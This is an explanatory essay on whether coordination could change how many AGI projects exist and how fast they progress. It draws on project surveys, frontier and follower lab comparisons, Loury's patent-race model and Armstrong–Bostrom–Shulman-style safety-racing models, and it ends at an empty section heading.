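# Can coordination shape how many AGI projects there are and what they research?

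## What counts as an AGI project, and what coordination could change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. General intelligence was one of the first aims of AI research, but it proved so hard that most of the field turned to narrower programs that would be useful sooner, and AGI became a fringe idea. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American and Chinese companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, chips and staff. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) reported that by October 2025 the goal of building AGI was shaping the leading laboratories' research plans as well as their marketing.

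Many organisations are now trying to build AGI. People who fear the outcome propose coordination, meaning any arrangement in which projects or states change what they do because others agree, or are required, to do the same. A common reply is that the projects will continue regardless. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the version common in Washington, which is that the United States can't risk slowing down because China won't. Checking that reply requires first defining what counts as a project and what it means for one to continue.

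### Definitions of AGI and the count of projects

An AGI project is an organisation or programme that is trying to build AGI, whether or not it is among the most advanced. The number of projects depends heavily on how AGI is defined.

Some definitions of AGI require only breadth. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and notes that a general system need not be advanced. By this definition, a five-person start-up with an unusual theory of cognition counts as an AGI project, and so does a university group that simulates brains. The survey found 72 AGI projects.

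*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much higher standard, requiring AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, drawn from a psychological model called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and scores AI systems on adapted versions of psychological tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the second figure is out of date. Under this definition, a project that aims only for a broad but weak reasoner is not trying to build AGI, so some of the 72 would probably drop out of the count.

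*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines AGI more broadly, which increases the number of projects that count. The lowest of its three levels, "embryonic" AGI, covers systems that usually match or beat people on specific benchmark tasks, and the paper places the best systems of 2024 there. By this definition, every company with a competitive general-purpose model already has an AGI, including companies that may not want to build anything more ambitious.

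Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework rates systems by how capable and how general they are, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), it treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. Anyone who wants to count AGI projects therefore has to pick a level first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework came from a frontier laboratory with a material interest in how its own systems are rated, and that it provides for no outside verification or appeal.

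Judging whether a project intends to build AGI is as difficult as defining the term. What an organisation is trying to build is a better test than whether it uses the word. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI" instead, though the website Keep the Future Human says he means something many people would call AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Applied strictly, that rule could wrongly exclude Anthropic. The researchers also found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they counted those separately.

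### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has twice tried to list every active AGI project. In 2017 its director, Seth Baum, went through eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists of projects and the results of keyword searches. The resulting paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, listed 45 projects in 30 countries. For the 2020 survey, he and two colleagues also used the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They listed 72 projects in 37 countries.

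Most of that 60% increase over three years comes from a wider search. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the wider search to 2017, they found that 70 projects had been active then, not 45. The search therefore accounts for 25 of the 27 extra projects, and the actual increase was only two. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had lapsed, while 15 new ones had started.

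Both totals are lower bounds. The researchers used only openly published information and searched mainly in English, so they could have missed secret projects and those that published only in Chinese or Russian. The rule on deep learning, a field that had grown too large to survey project by project, also kept the total down. The 2020 figure is probably less complete, because by then the researchers could find projects that had been active in 2017 but went public later. They had no such hindsight for 2020. However, the method could also count inactive projects, because it treated a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years. A project that disbanded in 2019 is therefore still among the 72.

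The list quickly became outdated. The four largest projects on it were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project). Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do not appear.

No later census by the same method seems to exist. StartUs Insights' commercial *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Market Report 2025* gives a count of more than 520 AGI companies. Because a market count can include firms that are not trying to build AGI themselves, the difference between 72 and 520 does not show that the number of projects has multiplied by seven.

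### Frontier developers and followers

A frontier developer is a project whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time. A follower is a project that reaches a given capability some months after the frontier developers.

In late November 2026 Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the frontier. Two days earlier Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had called the frontier a two-horse race because the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Google was not far behind, since in October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had put its Gemini 4 Argon level with Anthropic's second-best model on the same index.

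The order also changes fast. In the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's (2026) ranking of laboratories on 4 September, Anthropic and OpenAI led, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which Gul lists as xAI), the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. By 13 November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just taken first place on the company's index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had risen from seventh to first and lost the lead in ten weeks. So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make a sensible list for the end of 2026, and Meta and SpaceXAI are the obvious candidates to join it.

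This does not mean that the leaders have AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The followers are more numerous and harder to list. Gul writes that dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as the better-known DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. A company that trails on general measures can still lead in one field, as ByteDance arguably does with its video generator, Seedance. It is also uncertain how many of these companies are AGI projects, since Gul thinks China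 cares more about practical applications than about a leap to AGI.

The distinction between these groups matters because a measure can cover all of one and almost none of another. For example, an agreement among three companies would cover the whole frontier as it stood in November 2026 but exclude nearly every AGI project in the world.

### Number, pace and direction

Coordination could change how many projects there are, how fast they improve their systems, or what they research. A measure that changes one of these may not affect the others.

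Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with a model called LongCat 2.0. This increased the number of developers by one, but did not by itself change how fast OpenAI was improving its models or the methods it used.

A limit on the computing power laboratories may use would affect *pace*. The same companies would pursue the same research, but their systems would improve more slowly.

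The Human Brain Project is an example of how funders can shape the *direction* of research. The European Commission supported it on a large scale because, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues, it hoped a computer simulation of the brain could revive the European economy. The Commission could have spent the same money on a different route to AGI without changing the number of projects.

Some measures work on more than one of the three. ChinaTalk treats a restriction on using AI to automate AI research as a way to slow development, which it is, but the restriction also closes off a line of research. A rule that made laboratories hold finished models back for longer safety testing would leave their building speed and methods unchanged, so ChinaTalk declines to call it pacing. It would still affect the followers, who learn a good deal from each new American model and would have to wait longer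 for the next one.

### From shared information to a single project

The lightest form of coordination is sharing information about safety and progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word in a text. A lower score means the model has learned more of the patterns in its training data. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI offered perplexity as a metric that could help developers pace frontier AI work. For now it can do so only within one company because, as Parekh explains, each laboratory measures perplexity on its own data and the scores don't compare cleanly.

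To make their metrics comparable, the companies would need a common test, which would be the next form of coordination, a common standard. Standards can also cover people and procedures. For example, OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess a laboratory's work from inside it. In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards at research institutions with the power to restrict AGI research that was too dangerous. Publishing a metric does not necessarily change the number, pace or direction of projects, but a review board changes a project's direction as soon as it refuses permission.

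Pacing goes further by deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has published two essays in favour of it. Legal limits go beyond voluntary pacing because they bind projects that would rather not take part. Fitzgerald and colleagues review many such proposals, including American regulation that might lead to a treaty, a treaty to stop dangerous work from moving to unregulated countries, international control under the United Nations, and abandoning AGI research altogether. Several writers also proposed global surveillance to find hidden projects. The furthest step would be for developers or states to merge their efforts into one project. A merger would directly reduce the number of projects, but it would not necessarily slow progress, since the combined project would also have the combined chips.

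### What "regardless" could mean

The claim that projects will continue regardless can mean that at least one project will continue, that several will, or that the total number will not fall. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and each can be true of one group of projects and false of another.

If AGI projects of every size count, the claim that at least one continues is hard to doubt and nearly impossible to refute, because a complete halt would have to include tiny start-ups and secret programmes that no census has captured. That version of the claim is not very interesting, since the surviving project might never come near AGI. The claim is more serious when limited to frontier projects, and the evidence to look for is whether anyone outside an agreement, or willing to cheat on it, has the means to work at that level. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI might come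 from anywhere with enough research talent and modest computing resources. Parekh now puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. If frontier work needs anything like that much spending, few groups can do it, and they will find it hard to hide.

The claim that several projects would continue is the one that matters for a race, because a single remaining project would have no rivals. Testing it requires evidence of how rivals behave when one project slows down, and how much they depend on that project. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would probably continue but lose some speed, because part of their speed comes from following close behind those companies. It therefore considers the common assumption that they would carry on at about the same speed until they took the lead too simple.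 The prediction that China won't slow down is weaker than the prediction that it won't stop.

Testing whether the total falls would require counting projects by the same method before and after a measure took effect. The GCRI surveys are the closest available example. They recorded 15 new projects and 13 that lapsed between 2017 and 2020, when no treaty or licensing law was holding AGI projects back. These figures reflect ordinary turnover and don't support the sceptics, because they can't be used to estimate how many founders a law would have deterred. Even a proper before-and-after count could mislead. If the total rose from 70 to 80 after a treaty, the treaty would look like a failure, though without it the total might have reached 150. A law could also eliminate dozens of small projects without affecting Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

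## What makes projects start, continue and stop

AGI projects were starting and lapsing long before anyone proposed to coordinate them, so other forces already determined how many there were. Coordination would have to work through those forces or against them. Economists have a simple model of this process, which they developed to study patent races.

### The economics of entry

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined several identical firms racing to make the same invention. Each pays a cost x at the start, which gives it a success rate h, roughly its chance of finishing in any given year. The first to finish takes the whole prize, V. Money that arrives later is worth less, and the discount rate r measures how much less. If n firms enter, each can expect to gain

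V·h/(r + n·h) − x

The fraction h/(r + n·h) is a firm's chance of winning, marked down for the time it will probably have to wait. Each rival adds another h to the bottom of the fraction and so makes it smaller. (Loury treats the prize as a stream of income; V here is what that stream is worth as a lump sum.)

Firms keep entering as long as the next one can expect a gain, which holds while n, the number of firms including the newcomer, is below V/x − r/h. The number of firms therefore depends mostly on V/x, the size of the prize relative to the cost.

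Suppose that V = 100, h = 0.1 and r = 0.05. It may help to think of billions of dollars and of years. If entering costs 5, the results look like this:

| Firms | Expected gain of each firm | Expected gain of all firms together | Expected wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 10 years |
| 2 | 35.0 | 70.0 | 5 years |
| 3 | 23.6 | 70.7 | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 17.2 | 68.9 | 2.5 years |
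| 10 | 4.5 | 45.2 | 1 year |
| 19 | 0.1 | 2.4 | about 6 months |
| 20 | −0.1 | −2.4 | 6 months |

Free entry gives 19 firms, because the nineteenth can still expect to gain a little and a twentieth would expect to lose. As a group, the firms would do best with three, but more enter because a newcomer's expected winnings come mostly from its rivals. The fourth firm can expect 22.2 in prize money before costs, but its entry raises the firms' total expected prize money by only 3.2, since one of the others would probably have won fairly soon anyway. The remaining 19 is prize money its rivals would otherwise have expected to win. The fourth firm spends 5, so entering is profitable for it but leaves the group worse off.

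If the cost rises to 30, only two firms enter, because a third would expect to lose 1.4. The higher cost alone removes 17 projects, without any agreement between firms, and the expected wait for a first success grows from about six months to five years. But rising costs reduce the number of projects only when expected rewards rise more slowly. If the prize, V, also doubles to 200, six firms enter instead of two.

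The example fixes each firm's spending, but Loury's model lets firms choose how much to spend. Each firm then spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the first success still comes sooner. Loury also shows that the number of entrants stays finite only if very small efforts are disproportionately unproductive, so that a firm has to reach a certain scale before entering is worthwhile. This condition fits the training of large AI models fairly well, but perhaps not a five-person start-up working on a new theory of cognition.

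Firms in this model pay only once, when they enter, so stopping later saves them nothing. Suppose 19 firms have each paid 5 and the prize then falls to 50. Only nine would have entered for that prize, but all 19 carry on. AI developers are less locked in, because each generation of models needs new spending and gives them another chance to stop. Long contracts for chips and data centres make stopping harder.

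Loury's model leaves out several things that matter for AGI. Its firms earn nothing before the race ends, whereas AI companies sell their models along the way. Some projects have state funding, or founders who want the prestige of being first, and may continue at an expected loss. The firms in the model also learn nothing from each other, so it can't represent followers. It also leaves out harm to people who have no stake in the race. If the invention could hurt them, the best number of firms for society may not be three, but the firms' own reasons to enter would not change.

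### Training costs, chips and acquisitions

The cost of competing at the frontier has risen a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 had in 2023. It estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much as GPT-4, so the increase isn't steady. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The estimates cover only the training of the finished model, not salaries or experiments.

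Chips are scarce as well as expensive. In June 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, and that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A newcomer that wants to train a large model therefore has to compete for chips, and for the electricity to run them, with companies that already have paying customers waiting.

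A few organizations also control most of the chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. China's domestic chipmakers won't close that gap soon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an Anthropic policy paper cites a forecast that Huawei will supply 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic was arguing for tighter chip export controls, so it had a reason to prefer a forecast in which those controls work.

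An industry can be open to anyone and still contain few firms. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* describes work from 1998 in which the economist John Sutton derived a minimum level of concentration for an industry with free entry. If AGI development is like that, one would expect few projects at the frontier even without a cartel or treaty.

Acquisitions can reduce the number of projects further, although the buyer often hires the staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had been training its own large models, and Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Three months later Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, another start-up aiming at general intelligence. Neither deal was formally a takeover, but each left one fewer independent project. By contrast, xAI went on training models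 after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so the number of deals is a poor measure of how many projects have been lost.

### Revenue, investors and national ambitions

The leading companies now earn a lot of money before anyone has built AGI, which helps cover these costs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion and attributes its growth to coding and similar work. In Loury's model, such revenue can greatly increase the number of firms that enter. If each firm in the example pays 30 but recovers 20 through sales, its net cost is 10 and nine firms enter instead of two.

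Investors supply more money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it joined the stock market in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that xAI raised $20 billion in a single round. Projects behind the leaders raise smaller but still large sums. Zvi's *AI #173* reported in June that DeepSeek was raising $7.5 billion at a $50 billion valuation.

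Sales do less to sustain the projects that trail the leaders. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses, at least while their managers think it is worth the money. A start-up without a parent company depends on investors, so it would be more exposed if they lost interest.

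Governments can keep projects going that neither customers nor investors would support. Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, quotes them both and points out that such statements put the value of winning as high as it can go. A government that believes this value, Loury's V, is so high will pay almost any amount for projects.

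China's government may not see the matter the same way. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and healthcare, and that AGI is not their goal. Chinese companies may still have that goal, and a policy of spreading AI gives them customers.

Smaller countries start projects too. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models with public support, and in January 2026 it dropped two of them after a first evaluation. The ministry wanted capable models under Korean control, which is a more modest aim than AGI. It wanted Korean projects even though American ones already existed, so a strong foreign leader was a reason to enter, an incentive missing from the patent race.

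### Laboratories founded since 2024

Many new AGI projects are started by people who leave existing ones. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and was valued at $32 billion by April 2025, without a product. It planned to avoid pressure from customers by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired his chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead.

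Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within about five months. The company works on AI that collaborates with people, and its first product helps researchers adapt open-weight models. Two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models, relying heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He thinks language models are a dead end, and his company is building "world models" that learn to predict how physical situations develop.

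All four founders or founding teams could raise a billion dollars or more on their reputations, so lack of money doesn't stop well-known researchers from starting. But even $2 billion is less than 1% of what Anthropic or OpenAI has committed to spend on computing power, and none of the four was among the frontier developers by late 2026. To catch up, a new laboratory at this scale has to hope that a different method needs less computation. Otherwise it has to settle for being a follower.

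### Following is cheaper than leading

Unlike the losers in Loury's model, who get nothing, an AI company that comes second can copy a good deal from the winner. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much computation to train its model. Some of that saving reflects better methods across the whole field, which benefit the leaders too. Still, a company that can accept being a few months behind can evidently stay in the field on a much smaller budget.

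ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. One form of it is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Followers can also read published methods, download open-weight models, hire staff who know what worked, and buy training data for much less than the leaders paid a few months earlier. Distillation has grown quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected training data through about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

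The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much this helps. The think tank calculates that Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind, based on the difference in computing power and how capabilities have usually grown with it. It estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. There is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure, but ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of drafting is probably larger because distillation is only part of it.

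American companies are trying to stop followers from collecting their models' outputs and training on them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have reduced the data such efforts collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Some outputs will be hard to withhold, because a customer who uses a model to write software has to see the finished code and most of the steps the model took, and followers can train on those.

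Low-priced followers can also reduce the prize for leading. Cloutier and colleagues think Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If customers accept a six-month-old AI model for a lower price, the leader has less time to recover its costs. In Loury's model, that would reduce the number of firms willing to lead without reducing the number willing to follow.

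### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on its index was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag is a reasonable guide to how far followers trail the leaders, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese followers. It is not an exact measure, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has released an open one.

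In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking and other cyber skills. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying the result to other capabilities.

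That warning seems sensible, because a follower can be close on one kind of task and far behind on another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reported that, in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders at developing working exploits.

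Published estimates of the gap are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate for Chinese models, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that Epoch and the American government's testers use simple setups without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. It is hard to tell whether this makes the estimated gap too large or too small.

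Dario Amodei's estimate is broader. According to ABC News, he said in November 2026 that the American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a real sacrifice, and short leads make that sacrifice look larger. But his range fits the independent measurements fairly well, especially if those measurements are somewhat low.

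### Slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model slowed one project but did not change the number of projects. The company moved the first stage of training from November to January to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that smaller research continued, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time but far from all of it. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently.

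Anthropic's management does not intend to leave the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgment itself, while answering to new shareholders. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already warned investors, in the filing for its stock market listing, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

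### Which projects would continue regardless

At the frontier, these forces support the claim that at least one project would continue if coordination were voluntary and incomplete. The leaders have revenue, investors and governments behind them, and each has rivals close enough to benefit if it stops. These forces also support, with less certainty, the claim that several would continue. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. Nearly two years and hundreds of billions of dollars later, there are still about three companies at the frontier. Money has kept them going without adding many more, and a fall in revenue or a shortage of chips could remove one, so there is little support for the claim that the number at the frontier can't fall.

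Several followers would quite likely continue through almost any agreement among the leaders, because followers are numerous and spread across several countries, and many need only a fraction of the leaders' computing power. The number of followers could even grow, though they might progress more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that if Chinese developers could no longer learn from American ones, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

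Loury's model also suggests why one company's decision to quit may change so little. In the example with a cost of 30, two firms compete and each expects to gain 10. If one withdraws, the other's expected gain rises to 36.7, but a newcomer can then expect to gain 10 by entering, which brings the number of firms back to two. A measure that raises the cost to 45 for everyone would leave only one firm, because a second would expect to lose money. Real newcomers can't replace Anthropic or OpenAI that easily, since they would need the chips and the staff first. The nearest replacement is a follower, which would need at least several months to catch up.

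## How the number of competitors affects safety

Loury's model counts only the firms' own gains and costs. If the technology they are racing to build could also cause a disaster, extra firms could make one more likely in two ways. Each project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system, and competition may push every project to take less care. A merger that closes a project can reduce both problems. A common safety standard can make each project more careful, but it doesn't reduce the number of projects.

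### Each project as another chance of disaster

Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, whatever the others do. With n projects, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^n, or 5% for one project, 9.8% for two and 22.6% for five. To bring the total for five projects down to 5%, each would have to cut its own risk to about 1%. The total risk grows with the number of projects even without a race, since they could all be equally careful and unaware of each other.

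The calculation probably overstates the effect. Projects that use similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes, and if all five succeeded or failed together, the total risk would stay at 5%. Projects also differ a lot in how dangerous they are, and a small start-up that never gets near AGI adds almost nothing to the total.

In one version of the model of competing laboratories in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger at a given speed. Extra rivals can lead each laboratory to do less research, but the total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five. Gan found this using particular values for the model, so it isn't a general rule.

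### Cutting corners to finish first

The best-known model of how competition affects safety is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers build nothing, so they can't cause a disaster.

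The value of µ determines how much being careless can help a team. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, that can bring the weakest possible team level with the strongest. If µ is 10, the extra point seldom changes who wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

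Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε·se/µ. The cost is that its AI is more dangerous by ε if it does win, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

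se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. More teams increase the risk because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, but the advantage it gains by neglecting safety stays the same. Since the formula depends on e and n only through their product, halving the enmity reduces the risk by the same amount as halving the number of teams.

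Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Balancing gain against cost in the same way gives

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. Capable teams take more care because they will probably win anyway, so the danger comes from weak winners. Writing A for en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)A) if µ is below A, and A^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

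If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), so the leader tends to choose less safety when there are more teams. The overall risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) if µ is greater than e.

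At maximum enmity (e = 1), these formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Importance of capability (µ) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
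| 10 | Its own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five usually makes a disaster more likely, often by a lot. The exception is when µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to be weak enough to take risks. But at maximum enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is already down to about 2.5%. This exception is therefore a poor argument for having more AGI projects unless the race is already fairly safe.

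### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

The table also shows that knowing more never makes the teams safer. With two teams and µ at 4, the risk rises from zero to 8% and then to 23% as they learn more about their capabilities. This would be a reason against having laboratories report their progress to each other.

The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it in a model of two competing states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state i beats state j with probability

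e^(m·k_i)/(e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners gains so little that neither state does it.

At higher values of m, learning a rival's capability can make the race either safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap have less reason to compete, because the weaker one probably can't catch up. If the gap is narrow, both cut corners on safety to get ahead. In the main numerical example, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that.

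Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented that build-up. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the race instead. The launch publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations.

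Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in a plain-language summary of the work that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested a lot in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. They think this happened because nobody was sure which research would pay off. That uncertainty may not last. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American work had become secret. If AGI research follows the same course, telling rivals about one's capabilities could be helpful early on but become dangerous near the end.

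Publishing research has a different effect from publishing a score. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately shared all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### Racing at an expected loss

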